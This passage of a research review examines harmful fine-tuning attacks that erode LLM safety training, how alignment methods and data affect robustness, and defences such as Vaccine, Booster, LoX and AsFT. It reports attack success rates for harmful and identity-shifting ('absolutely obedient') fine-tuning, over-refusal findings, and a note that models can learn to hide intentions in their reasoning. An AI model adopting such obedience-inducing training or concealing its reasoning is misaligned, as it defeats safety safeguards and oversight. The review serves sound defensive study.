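"Non-aligned" in the table doesn't always mean a base model. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024), which proposed the post-fine-tuning defence SOMF, began with WizardLM-7B-Uncensored and TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat. Both models already followed instructions but had no safety training, so the label is correct.

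The table's counts are also a poor guide to proportions in the field, because Huang and colleagues chose which defences to list. At least four of the non-aligned entries are their own group's work. SpecDef and the work by Ham and colleagues show that researchers were still using chat models in 2026, although all seven of the table's entries from 2025 and 2026 are non-aligned. Huang and colleagues record their literature search as finished in September 2024 and added later papers as they went.

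### The case for the chat model

Researchers who use chat models do so because a company that sells fine-tuning already has an aligned model and wants to know whether a defence will protect it. Ham and colleagues state this as an assumption of their experiments. They leave alignment-stage methods out of their main comparison because such methods search for a different set of safe weights, which is hard to do once a model has been aligned.

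Their own defence relies on the model's existing alignment. Before customers upload data, the provider trains a removable LoRA adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests. This adapter stays attached, with its weights frozen, while the customer's data trains a second adapter. Harmful examples in that data then have little effect on the second adapter, because the model already gives such answers. Afterwards the provider removes the first adapter, and the model's original refusals return. Since the method restores the safety the model started with, it makes sense to start from a model that has plenty. Huang and colleagues treat the chat model's unknown training as a possible confounder, whereas this defence is meant to preserve the effects of that training.

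Using a chat model reduces the part of the safety training that experimenters control, but doesn't always remove it. Ham and colleagues, for example, still add another adapter to strengthen refusals. By default, they train it on 2,500 harmful prompts with refusals and 2,500 ordinary prompts with helpful answers. When they used the refusals alone, the model refused everything.

Defences are also hard to compare when some start from a base model and others from a chat model. In an appendix, Ham and colleagues test RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster on a model they call only LLaMA3-8B. After fine-tuning, these models solved between 27% and 40% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 77.5% for their own method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attribute the poor results partly to differences between the provider's harmful data and the customer's, and partly to alignment-stage training, which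 they say leaves the weights worse at learning new tasks. But if the three older defences started from the base model, some of the gap in accuracy would come from the difference between a base model and a chat model.

Compute requirements are the other consideration, and they weaken the case for in-house alignment more than its users acknowledge. Huang and colleagues rank RLHF first among training methods because they consider work based on it more practical and of wider interest. The only advantages they list for less compute-intensive methods are lower demands on GPUs and time. Yet only two of the 38 defences in their table list RLHF as the fine-tuning method.

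In the SafetyLock experiments, repairing a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 7,622 seconds with DPO, which is itself simpler than RLHF, and 779 seconds with SFT on safety data. Memory use was closer, at 45 and 38 gigabytes. Most groups can manage a two-hour run, but a paper may need dozens of aligned models to cover different defences and settings.

Huang and colleagues add that LoRA is light enough for a large commercial service. This is a good reason to use it for the customer's fine-tuning, which the provider repeats for every upload. LoRA alignment saves the experimenters compute, but a provider does the alignment only once and can use far more compute for it, so the argument doesn't show that LoRA alignment is realistic.

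A released chat model largely avoids this problem because its developer has already done the expensive training. Llama-2-7B-chat comes with the RLHF that Huang and colleagues rank first, at no cost to the researcher. Starting from a released model also makes it easier to study large models. The SafetyLock experiments went up to Mistral-Large-2, which has 123 billion parameters, and a university group would struggle to align a model that large from scratch.

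In-house alignment is usually brief, but it can be more extensive. SOMF kept only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer from a public preference dataset, then trained its models with DPO on the resulting 50,000 pairs. That is ten times the number of examples in *Booster*, and the method is closer to what companies use. SOMF did this even though, as a post-fine-tuning defence, it could have started from a chat model.

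## What does a production-aligned model have that a self-aligned one lacks?

Llama-2-7B-chat and a Llama-2-7B that researchers align in-house start from the same pretrained weights, so any difference between them comes from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The self-aligned model has learned to give safe answers to one kind of harmful question. The chat model has also learned to hold a conversation and resist attempts to trick it, and its training included enough ordinary requests that it answers nearly all of them normally.

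### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

Meta began with SFT. Touvron and colleagues set aside millions of examples from public datasets because a much smaller number of carefully written ones gave better results. After they had collected a few thousand safety examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators', so they did the rest of the safety training with RLHF.

For RLHF, Meta's annotators compared answers from two versions of the model, producing 1,418,091 comparisons collected in weekly batches. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful but unsafe. A reward model becomes less accurate when the chat model starts giving answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the annotators kept comparing answers from the latest versions.

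Meta went through five RLHF versions. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling. For each prompt $x$, the model generates $K$ answers and the reward model picks the best one:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{k \le K} \, r(x, y_k)$$

The model then trains on $y^*$ much as it would in SFT. Only the 70B model generated these answers, and the smaller models trained on the selected ones. The 7B chat model, which most harmful fine-tuning papers attack, therefore learned a good deal of its behaviour by imitating the 70B model. Its training was somewhat closer to SFT than the label "RLHF" suggests. In the later versions, Meta added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses scores of the model's new answers as training proceeds.

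Meta also used context distillation on adversarial prompts. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before each prompt, collected the safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This could make a good answer vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

More than 350 people also tried to get the model to produce harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming. They found, for example, that early versions would write harmful content when asked for it as a song or story. Meta used these conversations in further training and repeated the exercise over several months. For the 7B model, the rate fell from 1.8 violating answers per tester per hour to 0.45.

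### What newer developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models more recent than Llama 2 (2023) have disclosed less about how much safety data they used. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining data, then used reinforcement learning methods similar to those behind its o3 model. It taught the models to refuse through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before answering. The model card doesn't give the number of safety examples or preference comparisons.

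Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is even vaguer. It describes the post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's, with an optional thinking mode added. The report lists the kinds of content Google DeepMind's policies prohibit and mentions "train-time mitigations" without naming them. It reports large safety improvements over Gemma 3 and few unjustified refusals, but gives no figures for either.

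The table compares these models with the in-house run from the survey by Huang and colleagues.

| | Llama-2-7B, aligned in-house | Llama 2-Chat | gpt-oss | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written example answers | 1,000 | 27,540 | not stated | not stated |
| Safety examples among them | all | a few thousand | not stated | not stated |
| Passes over the examples | 50 | 2 | not stated | not stated |
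| Preference comparisons | none | 1,418,091 | not stated | not stated |
| Harmful text filtered from pretraining | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reasoning before the answer | no | no | yes | optional |

The row on pretraining matters when researchers align a newer base model in-house. Meta didn't filter Llama 2's pretraining data for toxicity, so nearly all of the aligned model's safety comes from the researchers' own alignment run. Google DeepMind has already done some of its safety work on a Gemma 4 base model, and researchers can't measure how much that work contributed without an unfiltered version for comparison.

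Meta withheld the data for Llama 2-Chat's alignment, but it named the main steps and gave many of the amounts. Huang and colleagues' objection about unknown alignment procedures is therefore weaker for Llama 2-Chat than for newer models.

### Why the number of examples is a poor measure

Meta used about 27 times as many written examples as the survey's in-house run. The number of example passes was almost equal, at 55,080 for Meta's SFT and 50,000 for the in-house run, because Meta's model was trained on each example only twice while the in-house run repeated a small set many times.

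The 1.4 million comparisons are even harder to measure against an in-house dataset. They were used to train the reward models, so the chat model learned from them only indirectly, through the answers that those models scored highly. Also, only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. In 47% both answers were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe.

Meta's examples are also longer. Its comparisons come from dialogues that average 3.9 turns and about 800 tokens, while a typical in-house example is one question and one answer.

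The most important difference is probably the helpfulness data that a production-aligned model is trained on alongside its safety examples. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and increased the safety samples from none to about 100,000. The model handled dangerous prompts much better, and its average helpfulness score stayed the same, which they suggest was because it already had enough helpfulness data. In-house datasets usually have no helpfulness data, so the same 1,000 safety examples could have quite a different effect there.

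### Differences that a harmful score can miss

The two kinds of model can look equally safe on the standard test. After harmless fine-tuning, the self-aligned Llama-2-7B in *Booster* had a harmful score of 1.3. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.4 for Llama-2-7B-chat after harmless training on news classification. The papers used different tasks and tests, so the difference between the scores means little, but both are close to zero. Direct harmful questions are the easiest to recognise, and they are also the kind that models are trained on during in-house alignment.

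Meta's annotators wrote harder prompts by combining risk categories, such as terrorism or bad medical advice, with ways of disguising a request, including role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English. Meta's final safety test had 1,351 single prompts and 623 multi-turn conversations, and every model tested tended to give more unsafe answers in the conversations. Falcon, an open model from another developer, did particularly well on single prompts and much worse on conversations. Touvron and colleagues attribute the first result largely to Falcon's short answers and suggest that the second may be due to a lack of multi-turn training data. A self-aligned model also lacks this data, so it may well have the same weakness.

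OpenAI found a similar difference within its own tests. On single requests for help with non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers every time. On a newer set of mostly multi-turn conversations, which OpenAI designed to be harder and closer to real use, it avoided them 69.2% of the time for non-violent illicit requests. Production alignment leaves gaps too. OpenAI moved to the new set because its recent models had reached the ceiling of the old one.

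SFT on written refusals shows the model good answers, but not the bad answers it would otherwise have given. Preference training starts from answers that a model actually produced, so annotators can mark down its current mistakes. It can also penalise needless refusals, which matters because a dataset of harmful prompts and refusals contains no case in which refusing is wrong.

The prompt format also differs. In-house experiments mostly use Alpaca's plain-text template, while production models use special tokens to mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. Gemma 4's base and instruction-tuned versions end their output with different tokens, and Google DeepMind warns that anyone fine-tuning either version has to add the right one. A comparison between a self-aligned model and a chat model could therefore go wrong if the researchers used one template for both.

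Part of gpt-oss's safety training also depends on its chat format, which has separate roles for the system, the developer and the user. OpenAI trained the models on examples in which messages from these roles conflicted. The models learned to follow the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's, though they were generally worse at this than OpenAI's o4-mini. The Alpaca template has no such roles, so experimenters can't use a model aligned with it to study whether fine-tuning weakens this ranking.

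A model trained with deliberative alignment, such as gpt-oss, writes a chain of thought before it answers, whereas a self-aligned Llama-2-7B answers directly. OpenAI chose not to train the chain of thought directly against bad content, because doing so can teach models to hide their intentions. The reasoning may therefore violate the safety policy even when the final answer follows it. Anyone who reports a harmful score for a reasoning model needs to specify whether the classifier scored the chain of thought or the final answer.

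### What a small safety set achieves

A few hundred safety examples can make a model much safer if it also learns to follow ordinary instructions. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) trained LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, then repeated the run with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. Most of these were refusals written by GPT-3.5. Every run used LoRA for four epochs and the same ordinary instructions, so the effect of the safety examples is fairly easy to isolate.

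Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

Bianchi and colleagues also asked the models 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The questions came from an early version of XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The model with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as if they were dangerous. Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal this problem because they don't contain such questions. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless questions of this kind for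 the model to learn the difference.

Those 2,000 examples made up only 9% of the training data, and the model trained on each one four times. In the usual in-house run, all of the data is safety examples, and the model trains on each one 20 to 50 times. Over-refusal should be worse there, at least when the safe answers are refusals. The undefended *Booster* model and the refusal-only model that Ham and colleagues trained both fit this pattern.

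Bianchi and colleagues also found that the wording of the safety examples matters. They trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained only on questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions. Models aligned in-house on BeaverTails could have the same weakness, and the harmful score wouldn't reveal it because the training and test prompts are both mostly questions.

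These 2023 experiments used models that are now old, but newer work has found similar declines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applied safety SFT to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released chat model. The model's score on StrongReject, a test of how models handle harmful requests, rose from 44.83 to 90.48. But its score fell from 64.33 to 57.30 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and from 3.33 to 0.79 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

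Bianchi and colleagues saw no such loss, probably because their models learned safety and ordinary instructions together. The 2026 experiment added safety training to a finished model, which could then forget what it had already learned. The two studies also used different benchmarks, so this explanation isn't certain. The loss was largely avoidable. When the researchers restricted the safety updates to directions that should interfere less with existing abilities, the model still scored 87.43 on StrongReject, and its IFEval score recovered to 63.03.

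Reinforcement learning can also produce over-refusal if the reward covers only safety. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B with a reward from a safety classifier. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely high share of requests. Its scores on mathematics and coding tests barely changed, so those benchmarks again did not reveal most of the damage. When the reward also penalised excessive refusals, the safety rate rose from about 60% to over 97%, as measured by a separate classifier, without the same over-refusal.

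Qwen3-4B's starting figure was about 60%, even though its developer had already post-trained and released it. "Production-aligned" describes who did the training and when, but doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety. A careful in-house run could plausibly beat a weakly aligned release on some tests.

Llama 2-Chat also refuses some harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues measured a false-refusal rate of about 0.05% on ordinary prompts, even with all of the safety data included in training. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts they wrote to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Production training seems to make over-refusal rare in normal use without stopping the model from confusing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with harmful ones.

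### What the difference in weights contains

AsFT uses the same difference between chat and base weights as Safe LoRA, but during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. Yang and colleagues write that this difference "encapsulates the alignment efforts undertaken by LLM vendors" to make models safer, but it also reflects the effects of general instruction training.

Suppose that $W_{\text{help}}$ is a version of the chat model that received all of Meta's post-training except the safety part. Then the difference splits into two pieces:

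$$W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}} = (W_{\text{help}} - W_{\text{base}}) + (W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{help}})$$

The first bracket is what the model learned about being an assistant, and the second is what safety training added. Researchers can compute only the sum, because Meta didn't release $W_{\text{help}}$. When Meta varied the amount of safety data, it used about nine helpfulness samples for every safety sample even at the maximum. The first bracket could therefore easily be larger, although more data doesn't necessarily produce a larger weight change.

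Behavioural comparisons between the two models have the same problem. On ToxiGen, a test for toxic text about social groups, 21.25% of the base 7B model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.00% of the chat model's. Some of that improvement may come from learning to answer politely as an assistant, which Meta would have taught anyway.

Yang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the difference captures safety. When they moved a model's weights along this direction, the model stayed safe over a long distance, but it quickly became unsafe when they moved them in the direction of a harmful update. They also measured the cosine similarity between the safety direction and other directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.00063 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that harmful updates are almost perpendicular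 to the safety direction, and AsFT penalises any part of the customer's update that is perpendicular to it.

The near-zero similarity in the second result fits just as well with a weight difference that is mostly about things other than safety, such as how to hold a conversation, which harmful fine-tuning would not have to reverse. If the difference consisted mainly of safety training, and harmful fine-tuning worked by undoing that training, the harmful update should point partly backwards along the difference, making the similarity clearly negative. Yang and colleagues also derived directions from benign updates, but they tabulate similarities only for harmful and random ones. If benign updates were just as perpendicular, the result would be little evidence about harm in particular.

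AsFT worked as a defence in its paper's tests. When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, it lowered the harmful score of Llama-2-7B-chat from 17.6 to 4.0 with no loss of accuracy. But AsFT penalises weight changes in most directions, which also limits how far the customer's data can move the weights. This limit could account for part of the benefit, regardless of what the weight difference contains.

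In-house alignment makes it easier to isolate the effect of safety training. The correction $B_s A_s$ comes only from safety examples, so it is much closer to a pure safety difference than anything researchers can get from Llama-2-7B-chat. It still includes some other changes, because a base model trained on safe answers also learns to answer in full sentences. A better approach would be to train two copies of a base model on the same ordinary instructions, add safety examples to only one, and subtract one copy's weights from the other's. The models in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* already have this design, since they share 20,000 instructions and differ only in the number of safety examples added.

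## How much does the alignment training change measured vulnerability?

Training two copies of a model, one with safety examples and one without, is also the simplest way to measure how much safety training protects against a later attack. Other experiments keep the attack the same and vary the amount of safety training, the method or the choice of examples. Safety training usually helps, but the benefit ranges from about 30 points to almost nothing, and depends at least as much on the later fine-tuning as on the safety training.

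"Vulnerability" can mean the harmful score after the attack or the rise that the attack causes. These measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model whose score goes from 60 to 80 has a smaller rise than one whose score goes from 5 to 50, but it ends up much more harmful. A provider mostly cares about the final score.

### With and without safety training

In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B, the plain base model and one that had gone through their SFT alignment run. They used the same kind of customer data for both, 1,000 examples that mixed SST2 film reviews with harmful BeaverTails pairs. These are the harmful scores after fine-tuning.

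| Harmful ratio | Never aligned | SFT-aligned | Reduction from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 48.6 | −14.4 |
| 1% | 65.6 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| 5% | 81.0 | 52.6 | 28.4 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 55.2 | 22.4 |
| 20% | 79.2 | 60.0 | 19.2 |

The never-aligned model's one-word answers make the first row misleading. That model had no safety training to lose, so the ten harmful examples in the 1% row mainly taught it to answer in sentences again.

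In the other rows, alignment lowered the harmful score by 16 to 28 points. With 500 test questions, the standard error of such a difference is about three points, so the effect is clearly real. Huang and colleagues describe it as a reduction of more than 30%, but that is true only of the 5% row, and only in relative terms (a drop of 28.4 points from 81.0, or 35%). Their later survey uses the same results to say that SFT makes the model "slightly resistant". "Slightly resistant" seems closer to what a provider would care about, since the aligned model still gave harmful answers to between 49% and 60% of the questions.

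If vulnerability means the rise in the harmfulness score, though, the aligned model looks fairly robust. Its score was only 11.4 points higher after fine-tuning on 20% harmful data than on clean data. The rise is small partly because the alignment was weak. A model that already answers almost half of the questions harmfully has fewer safe answers to lose.

The benefit of alignment also shrank as the customer's dataset grew. Huang and colleagues kept the harmful ratio at 5% and increased the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples, which raised the number of harmful ones from 25 to 125. The aligned model's score rose from 49.6 to 61.4, while the never-aligned model's score fell from 79.6 to 75.0. The gap narrowed from 30.0 points to 13.6. The number of training steps also grew fivefold, so the extra harmful examples may not be the only cause.

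The customer's task mattered even more. The gap was 29.6 points with SST2, 30.0 with news classification and 10.0 with school mathematics. With AlpacaEval, a set of general requests that GPT-4 had answered, it was 4.8, which could be chance. The mathematics run processed at least ten times as many examples as the SST2 run, counting repeats, which might explain its smaller gap. But AlpacaEval had only 700 examples, so its small gap needs another explanation. A more likely cause is that AlpacaEval trains the model to give full, helpful answers to all kinds of requests, whereas SST2 only trains it to output "positive" or "negative".

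The choice of model made little difference by comparison. With SST2 as the task, alignment lowered the score by 31.0 points for OPT-2.7B and 28.8 for Vicuna-7B. The Llama-2-7B result is therefore probably not specific to that model, but all three figures come from SST2, one of the two tasks on which alignment helped most.

### More alignment data

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, directly varied the amount of safety training. They aligned Llama-2-7B with DPO for three epochs on 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 or 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between answers. They then ran benign fine-tuning on all four models, training each for two epochs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

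Each model answered 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of answers rated 5. Before the mathematics training, the four models had ASRs of 0%, 0%, 1% and 0%. Afterwards, according to the paper's main text, the ASR was 33% for the model with the least alignment data and 15% for the one with the most.

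The paper isn't consistent about the first of these numbers. Its appendix gives 53% for the model with 22,500 examples, and another table gives 47%. For the largest dataset the figures are 15% and 11%. The ASR falls in every version, and even the smallest gap, 33% against 15%, is about three standard errors. The two models in between had ASRs of 32% and 36%, so the decline wasn't steady, although with 100 prompts those two results are indistinguishable.

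All four models would have looked equally safe in a test before the mathematics training. The same problem affects in-house alignment. Checking that a model refuses harmful requests before the attack shows that the alignment run worked, but not how well the refusals will last.

The smallest of these datasets is more than twice the size of the largest in-house one described earlier (10,000 examples, in *Lisa*) and over 20 times the size of the one in the survey (1,000 examples). The experiment therefore tests larger datasets than most in-house runs use, and it doesn't show what would happen between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

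More data also meant more training. At a batch size of 128 and three epochs, 22,500 examples give about 530 updates and 65,600 give about 1,540. The model trained on the larger dataset may have been more robust because it saw a wider range of examples or because its weights moved further from those of the base model. Training on the smaller dataset for about nine epochs would help separate these explanations.

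Perin and colleagues also tried later training on Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, and on an identity-shifting attack, which uses ten examples to train the model to act as an "absolutely obedient" agent. They added a second model, Mistral-7B, which they aligned for one epoch. The table gives the ASR, as a percentage, after each kind of later training.

| Later training | Llama-2-7B, 22,500 examples | Llama-2-7B, 65,600 examples | Mistral-7B, 22,500 examples | Mistral-7B, 65,600 examples |
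|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 47 | 11 | 12 | 22 |
| Alpaca | 69 | 32 | 80 | 69 |
| Identity shifting | 69.3 | 84.3 | 48.3 | 36.6 |

ASR was lower with more alignment data in four of the six comparisons and higher in the other two. The identity-shifting figures are averages of three runs. For Llama-2-7B, the runs were 65, 65 and 78 with the smaller dataset and 85, 78 and 90 with the larger one, so the extra safety data seems to have made this attack slightly more effective. For Mistral-7B with the larger dataset, the runs were 68, 0 and 42, which differ so much that their average means very little.

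Perin and colleagues took the Llama model aligned with 65,600 examples and fine-tuned it on 100 harmful ones, which raised its ASR to 63%, but they don't report the same attack on the models aligned with less data. The best evidence that more alignment data helps therefore comes from benign fine-tuning.

### What changes in the weights

Perin and colleagues suggest that safety depends on a small part of the change that alignment makes to the weights. They call that change $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$, the aligned weights minus the base weights, and use singular value decomposition to find its $k$ largest directions. If $U_k$ holds those directions, then $\text{Proj}_k(M) = U_k U_k^{\top} M$ is the part of a matrix $M$ that lies along them. They compare two ratios:

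$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\|\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}})\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|}, \qquad R_{\text{ft}} = \frac{\|\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}})\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}\|}$$

Here $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ is the change from the later fine-tuning. If $R_{\text{ft}}$ is lower than $R_{\text{align}}$, the main alignment directions make up a smaller share of the total change than before. With $k = 10$, $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$ was 0.39 for the model with the least alignment data and 0.56 for the model with the most, so the more robust model kept a larger share.

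They read the drop as safety knowledge fading, but the ratio would fall even if fine-tuning left the alignment untouched. Suppose that $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ has no component along the $k$ directions and is perpendicular to $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$. Then

$$\frac{R_{\text{ft}}}{R_{\text{align}}} = \frac{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|}{\sqrt{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|^2 + \|\Delta W_{\text{ft}}\|^2}}$$

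which is always below 1. It is also higher when the alignment change is larger, and three times as many updates would normally produce a larger change. The ratio may therefore mostly reflect how long the alignment run was.

Their defence is a more direct test, because it strengthens the alignment without using any more data. LoX adds an extra copy of the main directions to the aligned weights:

$$W' = W_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha \, U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta W_{\text{align}}$$

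With $\alpha = 1.25$ and $k = 6$, the six largest directions become 2.25 times as strong. For the model with 65,600 alignment examples, this lowered the ASR from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, and from 32% to 9% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. So two models with the same alignment data can differ in ASR by more than 50 percentage points after the same attack.

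The strengthened model was more robust but less helpful. Before any fine-tuning, its helpfulness rating fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and its refusals became as short as "No" or "None". At $\alpha = 1.5$ it began to produce nonsense. Strengthening the alignment directions helps only if they already contain useful safety behaviour, and LoX did less for the model with 22,500 examples. That model's ASR after Alpaca fell only from 69% to 56%, and after identity shifting it rose from 69.3% to 81.3%.

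### Different training methods

A fair comparison of SFT, RLHF and DPO would require one base model and closely matched data. *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) instead compares released models whose developers used different methods. Llama-2-7B-chat had SFT and RLHF, Beaver-7B had RLHF on BeaverTails data, and Mistral-7B-Instruct had only SFT.

They attacked all three models with LoRA fine-tuning on two harmful datasets. In Shadow Alignment (SA), GPT-4 wrote the instructions and an older OpenAI model wrote the answers. Harmful SafeRLHF (HS) pairs red-teaming questions with answers from Alpaca. A classifier scored the models' answers to 50 harmful questions, and each result is the average of three attacks. The paper reports changes from each model's starting ASR, so the table adds each change to the starting ASR to give the final percentage.

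| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Beaver-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | SFT and RLHF | RLHF | SFT |
| Before the attack | 2.0 | 40.0 | 64.0 |
| After 10 SA examples | 8.0 | 48.0 | 89.3 |
| After 100 SA examples | 75.3 | 82.7 | 88.7 |
| After 10 HS examples | 90.7 | 78.7 | 88.7 |
| After 100 HS examples | 88.0 | 86.0 | 92.0 |

The original safety training made a large difference against a weak attack but almost none against a strong one. After the weakest attack, which used ten SA examples, the models were still more than 80 points apart. After 100 HS examples, they were all close to 90%, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

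Vulnerability can mean how much harmfulness rises or how high it ends up, and the two measures give different results here. Under the strongest attack, harmfulness rose by 86 points for Llama-2-7B-chat and by 28 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the model that was safest before the attack was the most vulnerable by the first measure. But the two ended up about equally harmful, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's harmfulness rose less because it started at 64%.

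The first rows don't establish that RLHF produces more durable safety than SFT, because the models also differ in developer and training data. Gong and colleagues note that Mistral's developer didn't emphasise safety techniques. Beaver-7B, with RLHF alone, was also far less safe than Llama-2-7B-chat to begin with. Any of these differences could matter more than the training method.

The number of attack examples doesn't reliably measure attack strength. Gong and colleagues made another set of ten SA examples using only instructions that all three models had refused. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on this set gave an ASR of 49.3%, compared with 8.0% for the earlier set, although the three runs varied a lot.

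The same paper has a better-controlled comparison, in which the researchers gave a released model extra safety treatment and then attacked it. One treatment, DINM, edits the weights to replace harmful knowledge with safe knowledge. Another, an unlearning method called SOUL, trains the model to lose particular knowledge or behaviour. The table gives the ASR of Mistral-7B-Instruct before and after an attack with ten HS examples.

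| Extra safety treatment | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 88.7 |
| DINM | 8.0 | 82.0 |
| SOUL | 34.0 | 64.0 |

DINM made the model much safer than SOUL did before the attack, but the attack removed most of DINM's improvement and much less of SOUL's. Since the base model, original training and attack were the same, this is good evidence that the kind of safety training matters separately from how safe the model looks beforehand. The result may not generalise, because SOUL made little difference to Llama-2-7B-chat, which reached 84.7% after the attack with SOUL and 90.7% without it.

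Akram and colleagues also used one base model, and they started from the same alignment dataset each time. They aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals in three ways: with Vaccine, with Booster, and with VaccineBooster, which combines the two in each training step. The combined update is

$$g = g_s + \lambda (g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient on safe data with disturbed embeddings, and $g_h$ and $\tilde{g}_h$ are the gradients on harmful data before and after the simulated harmful step. Every alignment run lasted three epochs. The attack was one epoch on 500 examples, all of them harmful.

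Before the attack, all three models refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards, Booster refused five, Vaccine three and VaccineBooster two. When Akram and colleagues repeated the whole VaccineBooster run with the same settings, the model refused four prompts instead of two. That change is nearly as large as the biggest gap between methods, which was three prompts, so these results are weak evidence that the choice of method affects safety after the attack.

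Their ranking by content is somewhat better supported. VaccineBooster's score from OpenAI's moderation classifier was 0.315 in one run and 0.329 in the other, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. Increasing the size of the embedding disturbance from 0.5 to 4.0 also lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.221, while the refusal rate was 40% at both sizes. So the alignment method may affect what a model writes after an attack without affecting how often it refuses. The comparison didn't include a model with plain SFT alignment, so the results can't show how much any of the three methods reduced vulnerability.

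### Which examples the model learns from

Two alignment datasets of the same size can also have different effects on measured vulnerability. Hsiung and colleagues tested this with the ranking described earlier, which compares the model's internal representations of the safety data with those of the customer's data.

They conclude that high similarity between the safety data and the customer's data makes a model substantially easier to jailbreak after fine-tuning, even when the customer's data is entirely benign. One possible reason is that similar inputs depend on many of the same weights, so training on the customer's task changes the weights that produce refusals. The measured effect was modest, and much smaller than the effect of the fine-tuning itself. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the scores of the models with similar and dissimilar safety data had both risen by more than 30 points, and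 they ended five points apart.

A provider could still use this finding. The provider can't tailor its safety data to a dataset that the customer hasn't uploaded yet, but it could keep several aligned models and fine-tune the one whose safety data is least similar to the upload. Hsiung and colleagues suggest this, and they report that low similarity adds to the protection from other defences.

*Pharmacist* (2025) chooses a subset of the original alignment data by optimising for safety, then aligns the model on that subset alone. With SFT, training was 2.46 times as fast as on the full dataset. Selecting data this way makes sense only if some safety examples contribute much more than others, in which case the size of a dataset is a poor measure of how much safety training it provides.

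The form of the safe answers probably matters more than their similarity to the customer's data. In the earlier comparison between *Lisa* and *Booster*, models trained on harmless answers and models trained on refusals differed by 33 points after benign fine-tuning, although other settings also differed. Gong and colleagues provide further evidence. They tried to repair Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning by training it on 1,000 instructions with safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safe and unsafe replies.

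This repair made some of the models much less safe. After benign training on mathematics, Llama-2-7B-chat had an ASR of 10%, and the safety training raised it to over 60%. After harmful fine-tuning, its ASR was between 42% and 90%, depending on the attack, and the same safety training left it between 64% and 67%. In all six cases, the final ASR was between 60% and 67%. It apparently depended on the 1,000 safe answers the model was trained on last, and hardly at all on how safe the model had been before.

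Training on more safety examples doesn't always make a model safer. A likely explanation in this case is that many of the "safe" answers are harmless replies rather than refusals, so the model learned to engage with harmful requests it would previously have refused. The training may also have been too aggressive. With LoRA, the model's mathematics accuracy fell from 25.0% to 6.1% during the repair, which suggests the damage extended well beyond its refusals.

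### Is there a dose-response relation?

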